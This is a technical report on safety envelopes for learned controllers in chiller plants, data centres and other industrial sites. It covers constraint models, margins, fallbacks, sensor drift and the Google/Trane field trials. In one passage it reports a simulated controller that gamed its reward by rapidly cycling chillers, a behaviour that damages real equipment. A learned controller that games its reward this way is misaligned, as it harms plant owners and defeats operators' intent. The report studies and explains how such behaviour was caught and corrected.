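# Safety envelopes for learned controllers in industrial plants: constraint models, override mechanisms and the limits of their guarantees

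## How a learned controller is connected to a plant and bounded

A learned controller is a program that chooses settings for physical equipment using a model or policy fitted to data. Companies now run such programs on cooling plants, distillation columns and other infrastructure, often to save energy. The equipment can freeze, overheat or fail to deliver what people need, so engineers add safeguards: fixed limits on the program's commands, models that predict problems, the older control system, operators with an off switch, and automatic shutdown. These safeguards are meant to keep the controller within a safety envelope, which is the set of allowed actions and plant states. Only some of the safeguards depend on a learned model, and when that model is wrong, the remaining protection comes largely from the others.

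### The chiller plant and its ordinary controls

In control engineering, a plant is the physical process being controlled. A chiller plant, which makes cold water to air-condition a large building, is a fairly simple example. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes the two water loops in such a plant. The chilled-water loop picks up heat from the building and carries it to the chiller, a refrigeration machine with a compressor. The chiller moves the heat, without mixing the water, into the condenser-water loop, which carries it to a cooling tower, where evaporation releases it outdoors. Sensors along the pipes report temperatures, pressures and flows.

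A setpoint is a target value for one of those readings, such as 44°F (6.7°C) for the water leaving the chiller. A local controller does the work of reaching it. Pertzborn and Veronica (2021), in *Baseline Control Systems in the Intelligent Building Agents Laboratory*, a primer for AI researchers new to the field, divide a local control loop into four parts: the process, a measurement of its state, a controller that compares the measurement with the setpoint, and an actuator. If the water leaves the chiller at 46°F, the error is 2°F and the controller speeds up the compressor. The usual rule is proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which computes the command u from the error e:

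u = Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

The proportional term reacts to the present error. On its own it can leave the process at a constant distance from the setpoint, so the integral term adds up past error until the gap closes. The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing, but it amplifies sensor noise, and engineers typically leave it out of heating and cooling loops.

The 44°F target comes from a higher level of control, which sets targets and decides which machines run. *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, calls this the supervisory level. In most plants it consists of hand-written rules known as a sequence of operations, and ASHRAE's *Addendum x to Guideline 36-2018* (2021) publishes such sequences for chilled-water plants. A typical rule, from *CCSM Measures for Central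 Chiller Plants*, raises the chilled-water setpoint up to 5°F above its design value as the load falls from 100% to 40%. Other rules determine when machines start and stop. In Pertzborn and Veronica's laboratory, the controller switches to the larger of two chillers after the load has exceeded 25 kW for more than ten 10-second steps, and switches back only once the load has dropped below 23 kW.

Changing a setting to save power in one part of the plant can increase power use in another, which is why people try to improve on the rules. Colder condenser water takes more fan power at the tower but less compressor power at the chiller. Warmer chilled water makes the chiller more efficient, by roughly 3% per kelvin according to *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), but in the plant modelled there it also required more flow, and pump power rises with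 about the cube of the flow. The gain from learning can be small. In one of that paper's simulated plants, a learned controller that chose the condenser-water setpoint and the number of chillers arrived at essentially the rule already in use and beat a tuned version of it by 1.3%, so a plant like that loses very little when it falls back on its rules.

### Where the learned controller sits

A learned controller usually takes over supervisory control and leaves the local loops unchanged. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe one that DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane built for commercial buildings. Every five minutes it reads 50 sensor-derived values and outputs 12 settings, including chiller temperatures, tower temperature, water flow and the number of pumps running. It "tunes the targets of a trusted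 controller", as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts it. Some designs bypass local loops. The hotel cooling system of Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Valves*, computes valve positions directly, without a local temperature loop, so safety depends more on the limits around it.

Much of this work uses one of two methods. Model predictive control uses a model of the plant to compute the best series of commands over a short horizon, subject to limits, then applies the first command and solves the problem again at the next step. Reinforcement learning fits a policy, or an estimate of how good each action is, to maximize reward over time; in Luo and colleagues' system the reward is the negative of the energy used. *A Central Chilled Water Plant Model for Designing Learning-Based Controllers* (2025) explains that a plain reinforcement learner learns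 limits by getting poor rewards when its actions break them, so its training simulator has to be realistic outside normal operation too. Luo and colleagues had found it very hard to get specific penalty values for violations, so they kept the limits out of the reward, and their program checks each candidate action against them separately.

In advisory mode, the controller recommends an action and a person decides whether to apply it. In closed-loop mode, the controller's output goes to the plant without approval of each action. Ali and colleagues' system has so far run only in shadow mode, in which software logs the recommendations and nobody carries them out. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that Google's data centres moved from advisory to closed-loop operation partly because operators found that applying the advice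 by hand took too much effort. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with eight other bodies from seven countries, advises plant owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it.

### One recommendation, from sensor to compressor

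Suppose the building's load is falling and the learned controller, in closed-loop mode, is evaluating an increase in the chiller setpoint from 42°F to 44°F. The building manager wants the water in the common supply pipe to stay at or below 45°F. The change is subject to these checks, the later ones only if something goes wrong.

| Check | Information it uses | Depends on a learned model? |
|---|---|---|
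| Action constraints | Proposed command, previous command, fixed limits | No |
| Constraint model with margin | Current readings, proposed command, past plant data | Yes |
| Local control system's limits | Command as received, local readings, fixed rules | No |
| Chiller's built-in controls | The chiller's own temperature and flow signals | No |
| Alarms and operators | Alarm thresholds, displays, the operator's knowledge | Not unless the display shows model output |
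| Safety instrumented system | Its own sensors and hard trip limits | No |

An action constraint limits the command itself. In one of Luo and colleagues' buildings, the chiller setpoint had to be between 40°F and 52°F, so 44°F passes. Their controller had 59 action constraints, which cut the possible combinations of settings from about ten million to about 100,000. Ali and colleagues also limit the rate of change. A valve may move at most 10 percentage points per five-minute cycle, so if it is 40% open and the policy proposes 75%, the command sent is 50%.

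The surviving candidates go to the constraint model, which predicts whether an action will break an observation constraint, meaning a limit on a future sensor reading. Luo and colleagues had 24 of these. Their constraint model is an ensemble, ten neural networks that share a design and a training set but start from different random weights. For each candidate the networks predict the highest (or lowest) value each limited reading will reach over the next 15 minutes, and the program keeps the candidate only if

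μ + ασ ≤ limit

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and α is a chosen multiplier. The term ασ is the margin, the distance kept from the limit to allow for error. With α = 1, the value Luo and colleagues used, a predicted peak of 44.3°F with σ = 0.4°F gives 44.7°F and passes. The same average with σ = 0.9°F gives 45.2°F, and the program discards the candidate.

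One standard deviation is a thin margin. If the true errors followed a bell curve with exactly that spread, an action that was only just accepted would still break the limit about one time in six. The disagreement among ten similar networks also may not match their actual error. The model predicts only 15 minutes ahead, but a chiller had to stay off for two hours once switched off, so Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to choose how many chillers to run.

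If no candidate remains, control returns to the sequence of operations. Otherwise the program adds a penalty for uncertainty to each action's predicted energy use, picks the action with the lowest total, and sends it to the building. In 5% of cycles it instead picks a promising but uncertain action to gather data.

The building's local control system applies its own checks and can change the command before passing it on. Gamble and Gao describe the same double check in Google's data centres, where a program in the cloud proposes commands and on-site software verifies them. Ali and colleagues give a separate program sole access to the building management system, and it writes commands only for units registered as live. Their envelope has no learned parameters, but one of its inputs can be a prediction, because one route from shadow to active operation requires a *predicted* violation rate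 below 40%.

The new setpoint then reaches the chiller, whose own PID loop adjusts the compressor. The chiller also has built-in protections. Trane's manual for one of its models describes a control routine that lets the machine run up to its low refrigerant-temperature limit without tripping, and an input that stops the chiller from running when water flow is lost. Both work the same way regardless of why the setpoint changed.

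If readings still go wrong, an alarm sounds. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, counts the operator as a component of this layer, along with the sensor, the annunciator and the equipment through which the operator acts. The operator can also disengage the learned controller, which hands the plant to the fallback controller. In Luo and colleagues' buildings, the fallback was the old sequence of operations, which ran by default, and the learned controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Software disengaged the learned controller automatically when it broke a constraint by more than a set tolerance or produced no action.

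The last check in the table belongs to a different class of equipment. HSE's *Control systems* distinguishes control, which keeps a plant within normal operating limits, from protection, which detects and stops hazards to keep the plant within safe operating limits. In refineries and chemical works, a safety instrumented system with separate sensors, logic and actuators provides this protection. In the order given by ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, a supplier's guide, this system takes over if the operator cannot deal with the alarm, and relief valves and dikes come after it. In a chiller plant, the nearest counterpart is a cutout such as the low-temperature safety control that ASHRAE's *Liquid-Chilling Systems* recommends to prevent freezing in the evaporator. But protection in a chiller plant is not always separate from control. In Trane's manual, the loss-of-flow signal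 goes to the chiller's ordinary controller, so a fault in that controller could disable both, a common-cause failure.

### Why one limit is exact and the other is a forecast

The program can enforce an action constraint exactly, because it has every number it needs before it sends anything. For example, it can check whether 44 lies between 40 and 52. It can't check a future reading this way, because the temperature of the supply water in 15 minutes depends on the weather, how many people come into the building, how dirty the heat exchangers are and whether a pump keeps working. Luo and colleagues concluded that they could not guarantee a limit on future readings, and designed their controller to respect such limits "if the prediction model is correct".

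An action constraint limits what a controller can command, which does not by itself guarantee that the plant stays in a safe state. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a trial in occupied housing, a fixed rule barred both controllers from choosing a thermostat setting below 17°C. According to the paper, this rule ensured that the house never became unsafely cold, whatever the policy did. But the rule limits only the setting, and the house reaches that temperature only if the heating works and is powerful enough for the weather.

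Observation constraints are most likely to fail when conditions are out of distribution, meaning unlike those in the training data. CISA lists such conditions as a cause of model drift, and a change in the production process can be enough to create them. Luo and colleagues met a version of this problem at the start, because their historical data came from the sequence of operations, which had kept many settings constant. Networks trained on that data often made predictions that did not depend on the proposed action but were still accurate on past data. Ten networks with this flaw could make nearly the same wrong prediction, and the margin would then shrink when it should grow.

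Sensors change too. Luo and colleagues describe a chiller whose own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the common pipe, so the controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get 45°F water. Once a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, the same command produces 47°F water, 2°F over the limit, until the controller is retrained. The command is within the fixed range of 40°F to 52°F, so it is not blocked, and the chiller does not trip.

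### Three meanings of "safe"

By one common definition, a controller behaves unsafely whenever it breaks a constraint, even if the violation is water 2°F too warm, which hurts nobody in an office. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) sorts safety claims by how firmly a system respects its constraints. The strongest claim is that the system never breaks one. Such a guarantee always rests on assumptions. For example, a common form of model predictive control tightens its limits to allow for modelling error, but its proof covers only disturbances within a bound fixed in advance. Claims for formal safety filters, which replace any action that cannot be shown to be safe, are also conditional. A weaker claim is that the system respects each limit with at least a stated probability, such as 99%. That figure also depends on assumptions, usually that future conditions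 will resemble the data behind it. The lowest level covers systems that only discourage violations with a penalty, which by itself does not establish how often violations happen.

Regulators and plant owners tend to use "safety" to mean a low rate of physical harm. CISA adopts a definition from the US standards institute NIST, which describes safety as freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property or the environment. A controller can meet this definition while breaking comfort limits every afternoon. It can also cause damage while respecting every limit on its list, if the list omits one that matters. Luo and colleagues found that facility managers easily recognised violations when they saw them but had great difficulty writing down all the constraints beforehand. Harm is the hardest of the three to measure because it is rare. If accidents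 occur independently at a constant rate, three months without one at a single site are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of twelve a year.

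## Field trials of Google's cooling controllers

Google has tested machine learning on live cooling plants since 2016, first in its own data centres and later at two commercial sites with Trane. The main public sources on the data-centre systems are short company posts. A full technical paper covers the Trane trials, including the faults the team found during them.

### From recommendations to direct control

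Google's cooling controllers grew out of work on forecasting. Gao (2014), in *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, trained a neural network on operating data from Google's data centres to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a site's total energy use to the energy its computers use. At a PUE of 1.1, cooling and other overheads add 10% to the computers' consumption. The network's predictions were off by 0.004 on average, or about 0.4%. This error was measured on plants running under their existing controls, so the network could still be wrong about settings that those controls had never used.

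Two years later, *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) described a system that made recommendations as well as predictions. One ensemble of networks predicted future PUE. Two more predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, and the software used them to check that a recommendation would not take the site past its operating limits, so the design included a separate constraint model from the start. When the team switched the recommendations on at a live data centre, PUE dropped, and it rose again when they were switched off. The energy used for cooling fell by 40%. The published chart covers one typical day, and the post does not report the number of limit violations. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 40% figure the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that reported savings are not always comparable and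 may offer little guide to what another site can expect.

Operators vetted the first system's recommendations before applying them, so they could catch one based on a bad temperature forecast. Direct control, which Google announced in 2018, removed that check. Gamble and Gao list eight mechanisms meant to keep the new system safe. Before a command goes out, the software discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the rest in the cloud and again on site. During operation, it monitors the plant for violations and keeps the cloud and the site in constant contact. After a violation, it switches automatically to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes, and the old on-site rules remain available as a backup. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands override the AI's.

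Screening out low-confidence actions helps only if the networks' confidence is low when they are wrong. Google also confined the controller to a narrower operating range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings. This protection does not depend on the quality of the confidence estimates, but Gamble and Gao expected to widen the range as the technology matured.

According to the post, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. These figures compare each plant with its own history before AI control, so changes in weather or equipment could account for some of the gain. The post does not report how often any of the eight mechanisms had to act. *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2 AI to Control Google's Data Center Cooling* (2018), in the trade magazine Electronics Cooling, noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished. These systems ran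 the cooling plant, and Google's server-floor controller is separate.

During a tornado watch in the American Midwest that summer, the controller changed a plant's settings in a way that the operators found counterintuitive, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). On closer inspection, the change was right for saving energy in those conditions. Operators who override every odd-looking setting will lose savings like these, but those who have seen several odd settings turn out well may be slower to step in when one is a mistake.

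Sources disagree about whether to call the data-centre systems reinforcement learning. Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, credit the 2016 result to reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed case of it, since the controller may have been a form of predictive control. The label makes little difference to safety, because in both the data-centre and the Trane systems, networks predict the results of many candidate actions and a program picks one.

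### How the controller chose its settings

The first Trane site was a university, where one chiller plant cooled several campus buildings. The second was a building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Luo and colleagues adapted the data-centre algorithm for these sites and called the result BCOOLER. Commercial buildings were harder to control than data centres because their demand changes with occupancy and the controller had to coordinate several chillers, which added settings and limits. The team had no accurate simulator of either plant and had to train the controller on the sites' own records.

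Every day the software retrained its ten neural networks on the data collected so far. Each network took the 50 readings and 12 proposed settings and output 25 predictions, one for energy and one for each observation constraint. The training targets came from the log. For commands sent at 2:00 pm, the energy target was the plant's average power from 2:00 to 2:15, and the target for a limit such as "supply water at most 45°F" was the highest supply-water reading in the same 15 minutes.

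The controller acts every five minutes, so that window also contains the next two commands. The networks therefore predict what tends to follow an action when the later commands resemble those in the log. If the later commands differ from those in the log, the same first command can lead to a different peak.

In each cycle the program has about a minute to choose settings. It generates candidates by changing the current settings, with small changes more likely than large ones. As it builds each combination, it drops any that break an action constraint. If more than 100,000 candidates remain, it keeps a random sample of about that size. The networks then score each remaining candidate. The table gives a worked example with four candidates, invented numbers and a 45°F limit on supply water.

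| Candidate | Predicted peak plus one standard deviation (°F) | Within limit? | Predicted power ± standard deviation (kW) | Score, normal cycle | Score, exploratory cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 43.4 + 0.3 = 43.7 | Yes | 412 ± 6 | −418 | −406 |
| B | 44.1 + 0.5 = 44.6 | Yes | 400 ± 8 | −408 | −392 |
| C | 44.3 + 0.8 = 45.1 | No | 380 ± 20 | none | none |
| D | 43.9 + 0.6 = 44.5 | Yes | 398 ± 25 | −423 | −373 |

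Candidate C would use the least power, but it fails the limit test, so the program drops it. In a normal cycle the program picks B, which has the lowest sum of predicted power and standard deviation. Candidate D has a slightly lower average prediction than B, but the ten networks' predictions for it vary more. Choosing the best of up to 100,000 predictions also tends to favour actions whose power use the model underestimates, and the standard-deviation penalty reduces this effect only when the networks' predictions differ.

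The program explores in 5% of cycles, or about 14 times a day. In these cycles it subtracts the standard deviation from the predicted power, so disagreement between the networks counts in a candidate's favour and D has the best score. It then picks a candidate at random, weighting each by e^(0.01 × score). If the scores are in kilowatts, D has a 39% chance, B 32% and A 28%. Exploratory actions must pass the same limit test as other actions. But exploration favours actions for which the networks' predictions are least certain, and forecasts of water temperature are also more likely to be wrong for those actions.

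The 15-minute window suits water flow, which responds to a new setting within about five minutes, but it does not suit every decision. Hand-written rules chose how many chillers to run, and the team left the chillers' rotation order, which can change only every few weeks, out of the trial.

### Writing down 83 limits

The controller always had to satisfy its 59 action constraints. Luo and colleagues say that a small amount of violation was acceptable for the 24 observation constraints. Compliance with these depended on a correct prediction model, and the paper has no estimate of how often the model was correct.

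Some limits were simple numbers. Others were formulas, such as this one:

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) · (o₁ − l₂))))

Here t₁ is a measured temperature. The other symbols are either readings or values the facility manager chooses, and both can change over time. The inner part of the formula is a sloping line with flat ends. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature, and the line runs from 48°F water on a 50°F day to 42°F water on a 90°F day. On a 70°F day the line gives 45°F, and the formula adds three degrees, so the limit is 48°F. The term h₃ is an overall cap, say 50°F.

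A limit of this kind can be wrong even when the forecast of t₁ is right. If the outdoor sensor reads 50°F on that 70°F day, the limit rises from 48°F to 50°F, and the program enforces the wrong limit. The margin does not cover this error because it reflects only the networks' disagreement about t₁.

Limits that are sensible individually can also contradict each other. In a hypothetical plant, one rule might require at least two condenser pumps whenever two chillers run, another at least 1,200 gallons per minute for each pump, and a third a total flow of no more than 2,000 gallons per minute. No command could satisfy all three rules with two chillers running. In some cycles of the trials, conflicting limits led the program to filter out every candidate, and the team had to work out with Trane which limits were causing the conflicts.

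The team also compared the controller's decisions with those of the old sequence of operations. Several times, the new limits had kept the controller from choosing an action that the old sequence had used. The team and Trane then relaxed those limits, which was reasonable because the plant had already run that way. However, this changed the safety envelope during the trial, and the people changing it wanted the controller to have room to save energy.

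A missing limit is harder to notice than a conflict, because nothing stops working. Wong and colleagues, several of whom had worked on BCOOLER, show the effect in a simulated plant with two chillers. They rewarded learned controllers for low energy use, acceptable temperatures and equal running time between the chillers. One controller learned to switch the chillers on and off every five minutes, because rapid switching at the start of a run quickly evened out their running times. It earned the highest reward, although such switching damages real chillers. When the researchers added a penalty for frequent switching, the controllers learned little of use. They succeeded with a pair of controllers, one of which decided when to switch chillers and could wait up to four hours between switches. The pair used 10% less energy than the rapid switcher. In the live trials, the two-hour limit on switching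 chillers prevented such rapid switching.

### Savings and limit violations

Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers daily for three months at each site. They discarded the two hours after each handover so that one controller's effects would not count towards the other's results. They then sorted the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and building load, compared the controllers only within matching groups, and weighted each group by the time the plant had spent in it. Without this matching, a run of cool days under one controller could have been mistaken for a saving.

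The learned controller used 9% less energy than the sequence of operations at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned that sequence before the trial, so savings could be larger compared with an average plant. These results are much stronger evidence than the comparison with past performance in Google's data centres. But the controller kept changing during the trial. Savings grew, and the team could not tell whether the cause was more training data, software fixes or the arrival of autumn.

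Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load. A plant running close to full capacity leaves the controller few alternatives and has little spare cooling to recover from a mistake, so the results from mild conditions may not carry over to the hottest days. Both tests took place in seasons of changing weather, and the published breakdown for one site runs from 19 July to 1 November 2021.

Part of the saving came from colder condenser water. The sequence of operations had kept the condenser water setpoint constant, while the learned controller set it lower on average, which reduced the chillers' work. Saving energy this way required settings with no examples in the historical log, and a model trained on that log is least reliable at such settings.

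The paper's chart of observation constraints covers one of the two experiments. The learned controller met the limits most of the time, about as often as the sequence of operations did, and both broke some of them. Where both controllers broke a limit because it was too tight, the team and Trane changed it. The comparison is useful because the owner would otherwise have used the sequence of operations. But an average compliance rate does not measure how far or for how long readings went past a limit, so two controllers with the same average can differ greatly in their worst hour.

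Automatic exits also complicate the comparison. When the learned controller broke a limit badly enough, control went back to the old rules, which had to bring the plant back into range. If the two-hour exclusion applied to the compliance figures as well as the energy figures, both omit the aftermath of these exits. The paper is unclear on this point and does not give the number of exits.

### Models that did not respond to the action

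The most serious modelling fault was that networks trained on the old controller's log often ignored the proposed settings. Ordinary accuracy tests do not detect this, because they use data from the same log, in which many settings never changed. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote tests that took a real moment from the data, changed one setting and compared the change in the prediction with the change they expected. In the records, two chillers used more power than one chiller when the building's load was around 200 tons of cooling, but less power at 800 tons. A network that predicts the same power for one chiller and for two fails the test at both loads. The team assembled a few dozen such relationships from engineering knowledge and analysis of the log. They decided whether to deploy a new model mainly by its average error across these tests.

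The team then cut the networks' inputs from the 176 available readings to 50, and for each group of predictions they chose the few settings and readings that mattered most. This made the networks respond to the settings, but in some cases it also made them less accurate on past data, which the team accepted.

The networks still could not learn some relationships, such as how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, even though those pumps use a lot of power. One solution was to discard the old controller's data and train only on data from the new one, which had tried a much wider range of settings. There had been about ten times as much data from the old controller. The new controller ran only on alternate days, so at one example every five minutes, three months would yield at most about 13,000 examples for networks with 62 inputs.

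Ali and colleagues encountered a related fault in their hotel cooling system. They built a simulator from the building's log that looked up the seven most similar past moments and assumed that the same thing would happen again. For most units, the valve had no effect on the simulated temperature. For some of the others, the simulator reproduced the correlation between hot rooms and open valves, which exists because the old controller opens a valve when a room is hot. A controller that treats this correlation as causal will operate as if opening the valve heats the room, which is worse than treating the valve as having no effect. They later abandoned the simulator, and now also measure how often their controller's larger departures from the old one are in the physically correct direction.

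Tests like these cover only relationships that someone thought to check. An expert knows what should happen to power when a second chiller starts, but would find it much harder to say in advance what should happen to 24 readings when several settings change at once in unusual weather.

### Drifting sensors and the 47°F setpoint

The plants also changed while the controllers were learning about them. Scale and dirt build up in a heat exchanger over months or years, and cleaning restores its efficiency at once. Sensor readings drift, then jump when a technician recalibrates the sensor. The software that passed the controller's commands to the equipment changed several times during the trial. Daily retraining helps the model adapt to such changes, but slowly. After a month of data, one new day makes up about 3% of the examples, so a model trained on the whole set mostly reflects the plant as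 it was before the change.

Luo and colleagues found missing readings, impossible values, sudden jumps and sensors stuck on one number. Some sensors reported in different units from those used in the limits. If an upper limit is set at 45°F but the sensor reports in Celsius, water at 60°F reads as 15.6 and does not trigger the limit. Automatic checks caught many of the problems in live data. Others were noticed only when engineers were watching closely, or after the plant had already dropped out of AI control.

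Ali and colleagues use five safeguards to protect their temperature forecaster, which learns after every cycle, from bad readings. The safeguards handle missing values, clip temperatures to a plausible range and cap the size of each learning step, so one corrupt reading can change the model only slightly. A sensor that is always 2°F off can still distort the model, because its readings pass the range check in every cycle and many small learning steps in the same direction add up.

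In the Trane trials, the controller chose a 47°F setpoint because the chiller's thermometer consistently read 2°F higher than the sensor in the common pipe. The 45°F limit applies to the pipe sensor's reading, which was then exactly 45°F.

The paper presents this as an improvement that the controller discovered, and it is one if the pipe sensor is right. But the controller knows only that the two sensors differ by 2°F. The same readings fit several states of the plant:

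| Which sensor is wrong | Chiller's reading | Pipe reading | True water temperature | Over the 45°F limit by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiller's sensor reads 2°F high | 47°F | 45°F | 45°F | 0°F |
| Chiller's reads 1°F high, pipe's 1°F low | 47°F | 45°F | 46°F | 1°F |
| Pipe sensor reads 2°F low | 47°F | 45°F | 47°F | 2°F |

In the last row, the constraint model correctly forecasts that the pipe sensor will read 45°F. The ten networks' predictions agree, so the margin stays small, and the log has no violation. A chiller with a fixed 45°F setpoint would have produced water at 45°F in this case and at 43°F in the first, staying within the limit both times but sometimes wasting energy. The fixed setpoint therefore gave some unintended protection, which the learned controller removed.

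Retraining makes this fault worse. If the pipe sensor drifts down by another degree, the software learns the new relationship and the controller raises the setpoint to 48°F, while the pipe reading stays at 45°F. The daily update, which corrects for a drifting chiller sensor, also makes the controller follow a drifting limit sensor. The action constraint on the chiller setpoint finally stops the rise at 52°F. If the chiller's own thermometer is accurate, the water can then be at most about 7°F over the limit. This loose bound does not depend on the networks or the pipe sensor.

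A plant with several chillers already has a third measurement that could settle which sensor is wrong. When a single chiller runs, its thermometer and the pipe sensor should nearly agree, allowing for their slightly different positions. If only one chiller shows a 2°F gap, its own sensor is probably wrong, but if every chiller shows the same gap, the pipe sensor probably is. Luo and colleagues plotted readings from single-chiller periods to show the drift, but they do not describe an automatic check that would stop the controller from using an unexplained gap.

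### Leaving AI control and returning to it

AI control began when an operator flipped a switch. It ended automatically if the controller violated a constraint by too much, or if a software bug or conflicting limits left it with no action to take. Luo and colleagues and Trane, the building-system provider, could also disable the controller whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable. After a manual stop, Trane had to flip the switch again before AI control could resume.

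Switching the controller off was therefore easier than switching it back on. Requiring a manual restart gives someone a chance to find the cause before the controller resumes. It also prevents the controller from turning on and off every few minutes while a fault persists.

The first automatic exit uses measured readings, so it can catch a violation that the constraint model failed to predict, but only after the reading has exceeded the limit by more than the tolerance. The second can act earlier, when every available action looks unsafe, but for observation constraints it relies on the same forecasts used to choose the previous action. Neither responds if the limit sensor reads low, as in the 47°F case, because the reading never crosses the limit and the networks still predict that some actions will comply. Only a person who compares the sensors or notices that the building is too warm or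 humid would then have a reason to intervene.

When the sequence of operations takes over, it also has to start from whatever state the learned controller has left. If the water is already too warm, the sequence has to work from that temperature with the equipment available. Google's 2018 design included a smooth transfer to avoid sudden changes at the handover. The paper on the Trane trials does not describe a separate test of the handover, and the analysis of energy use left out the two hours after each handover.

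### No separate test of any safeguard

The trials show that the controller and its safeguards together saved energy for three months at each of two sites. The safeguards were fixed limits, a learned constraint model, a margin, hand-written rules for the chillers, and engineers who regularly reviewed the controller's decisions and fixed the problems they found. Luo and colleagues did not test any safeguard by removing it. Weather, equipment and sensors kept changing, so each version of the controller would have needed a long run, and the trials were too short for that. Given the trials' limited scale and length, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* classes them as two field experiments rather than a broad and lasting rollout.

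The comparison with the old controller cannot establish how many violations the constraint model prevented, because every part of the new arrangement was present on every day that the learned controller ran. The model may have been essential, or the fixed limits and the chiller rules may have prevented most violations, in which case a worse model would have produced nearly the same compliance record.

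Alternating days with and without the margin would test it directly, but would cause some extra violations. An easier step would be to count the candidate actions that only the margin excluded. That count would show how often the margin changed the controller's choice, but not how often it prevented a violation, since the plant never carried out the rejected actions.

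## Operating records from server rooms, a distillation column and power stations

Outside the Trane trials, learned controllers have run server-room fans and a distillation column, and have advised the operators of coal-fired boilers. Public records of such use are scarce. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 control studies from their abstracts. Of these, 18 tested their controllers only in simulation, and five ran them on physical hardware or in a working facility.

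Four deployments are documented well enough to compare. *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu et al., 2018) reports tests at Google in which a controller ran the air-handling units of a data-centre server floor for about a day at a time. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu et al., 2025) reports more than 2,000 hours of controlling cooling units in two server rooms of a Chinese data centre. ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber, has used a controller from the automation supplier Yokogawa on a distillation column since January 2022. *DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu et al., 2021) describes a system that advises operators in four Chinese power stations.

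### Ordinary logs and three hours of deliberate variation

An air-handling unit cools hot air from the servers by passing it over a coil of cold water, then blows it into the "cold aisle" in front of the racks. Google's server floor had many dozens of these units, each with a fan and a water valve. The existing PID controllers kept the air leaving each unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it. A model trained on their logs could therefore predict the air temperature from the water temperature alone, without learning what the fan or valve does. The Trane team later had the same problem.

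Lazic and colleagues got better data by having the software vary every fan and valve at random for three hours. Every 30 seconds it changed each setting u by a random amount v, between −Δ and Δ, and clipped the result:

u(next) = max(u_min, min(u_max, u + v))

The range from u_min to u_max came from past operation, and Δ capped the size of each change, because large jumps can wear out the hardware. If a fan may run between 30% and 80% and is at 78%, a random change of +4 points takes it only to 80%. These limits need no model, so they applied even at the start, when the model predicted that nothing in the room would ever change. But they apply to each fan and valve separately, so settings that are individually normal can still form a combination that has never been used in the room, such as every fan at its minimum.

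The team then compared three linear models. The first was trained on the three hours of random variation, the second on a week of ordinary PID logs (56 times as much data), and the third on three hours in which the software always chose the best action according to its current model. Each model controlled the floor for about a day.

| Training data | Readings close to both targets | Cost when close to targets | Cost over all readings |
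|---|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random variation | 85.8% | 110.2 | 115.9 |
| One week of PID logs | 77.2% | 117.9 | 116.6 |
| Three hours of best-looking actions | 87.9% | 140.4 | 139.9 |

"Close" means within 0.25°C of the temperature target and within a similarly narrow band for air pressure. The controller trained on three hours of random variation was on target more often than the one trained on a week of logs. It cost about 7% less to run when only on-target readings are counted, but nearly the same over all readings. The costs of the model trained on best-looking actions show that a short period of new data is not enough without deliberate variation. One day per model is little evidence, but the random-variation model was cheapest in all four combinations of water temperature and server load that the team compared.

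Few plant owners will allow random variation in a working facility. Zhan and colleagues had 15 to 20 months of logs, which covered a similarly narrow range of settings. They used offline reinforcement learning, which fits a policy to a fixed log without experiments on the plant. They built some physics into the model, including a map of which cooling units affect which sensors. Their training objective also subtracts (π(s) − a)², the squared difference between the policy's action and the logged one, so the policy stays near settings that operators had already used. Weakening this penalty improved energy savings up to a point, but made the policy rely more on the model where it had less data.

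DeepThermal's developers could not experiment on boilers either, so they trained a simulator on one to two years of operating data and filtered what it produced. One filter adds small random errors to the simulator's inputs and discards predictions that change too much as a result. Another estimates how common a situation is in the real log. If the estimate p falls below a threshold l, the training program shrinks the reward r to

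r / (1 + κ(l − p))

With κ = 5, a situation 0.2 below the threshold earns half its reward. This makes unfamiliar settings less attractive without ruling them out.

The first filter would miss the fault seen at Google and in the Trane trials. A simulator that ignores a valve predicts the same thing however the valve moves, so its output looks stable and passes the test. Both filters also work only during training, so in the control room the operator has to notice when a recommendation is wrong.

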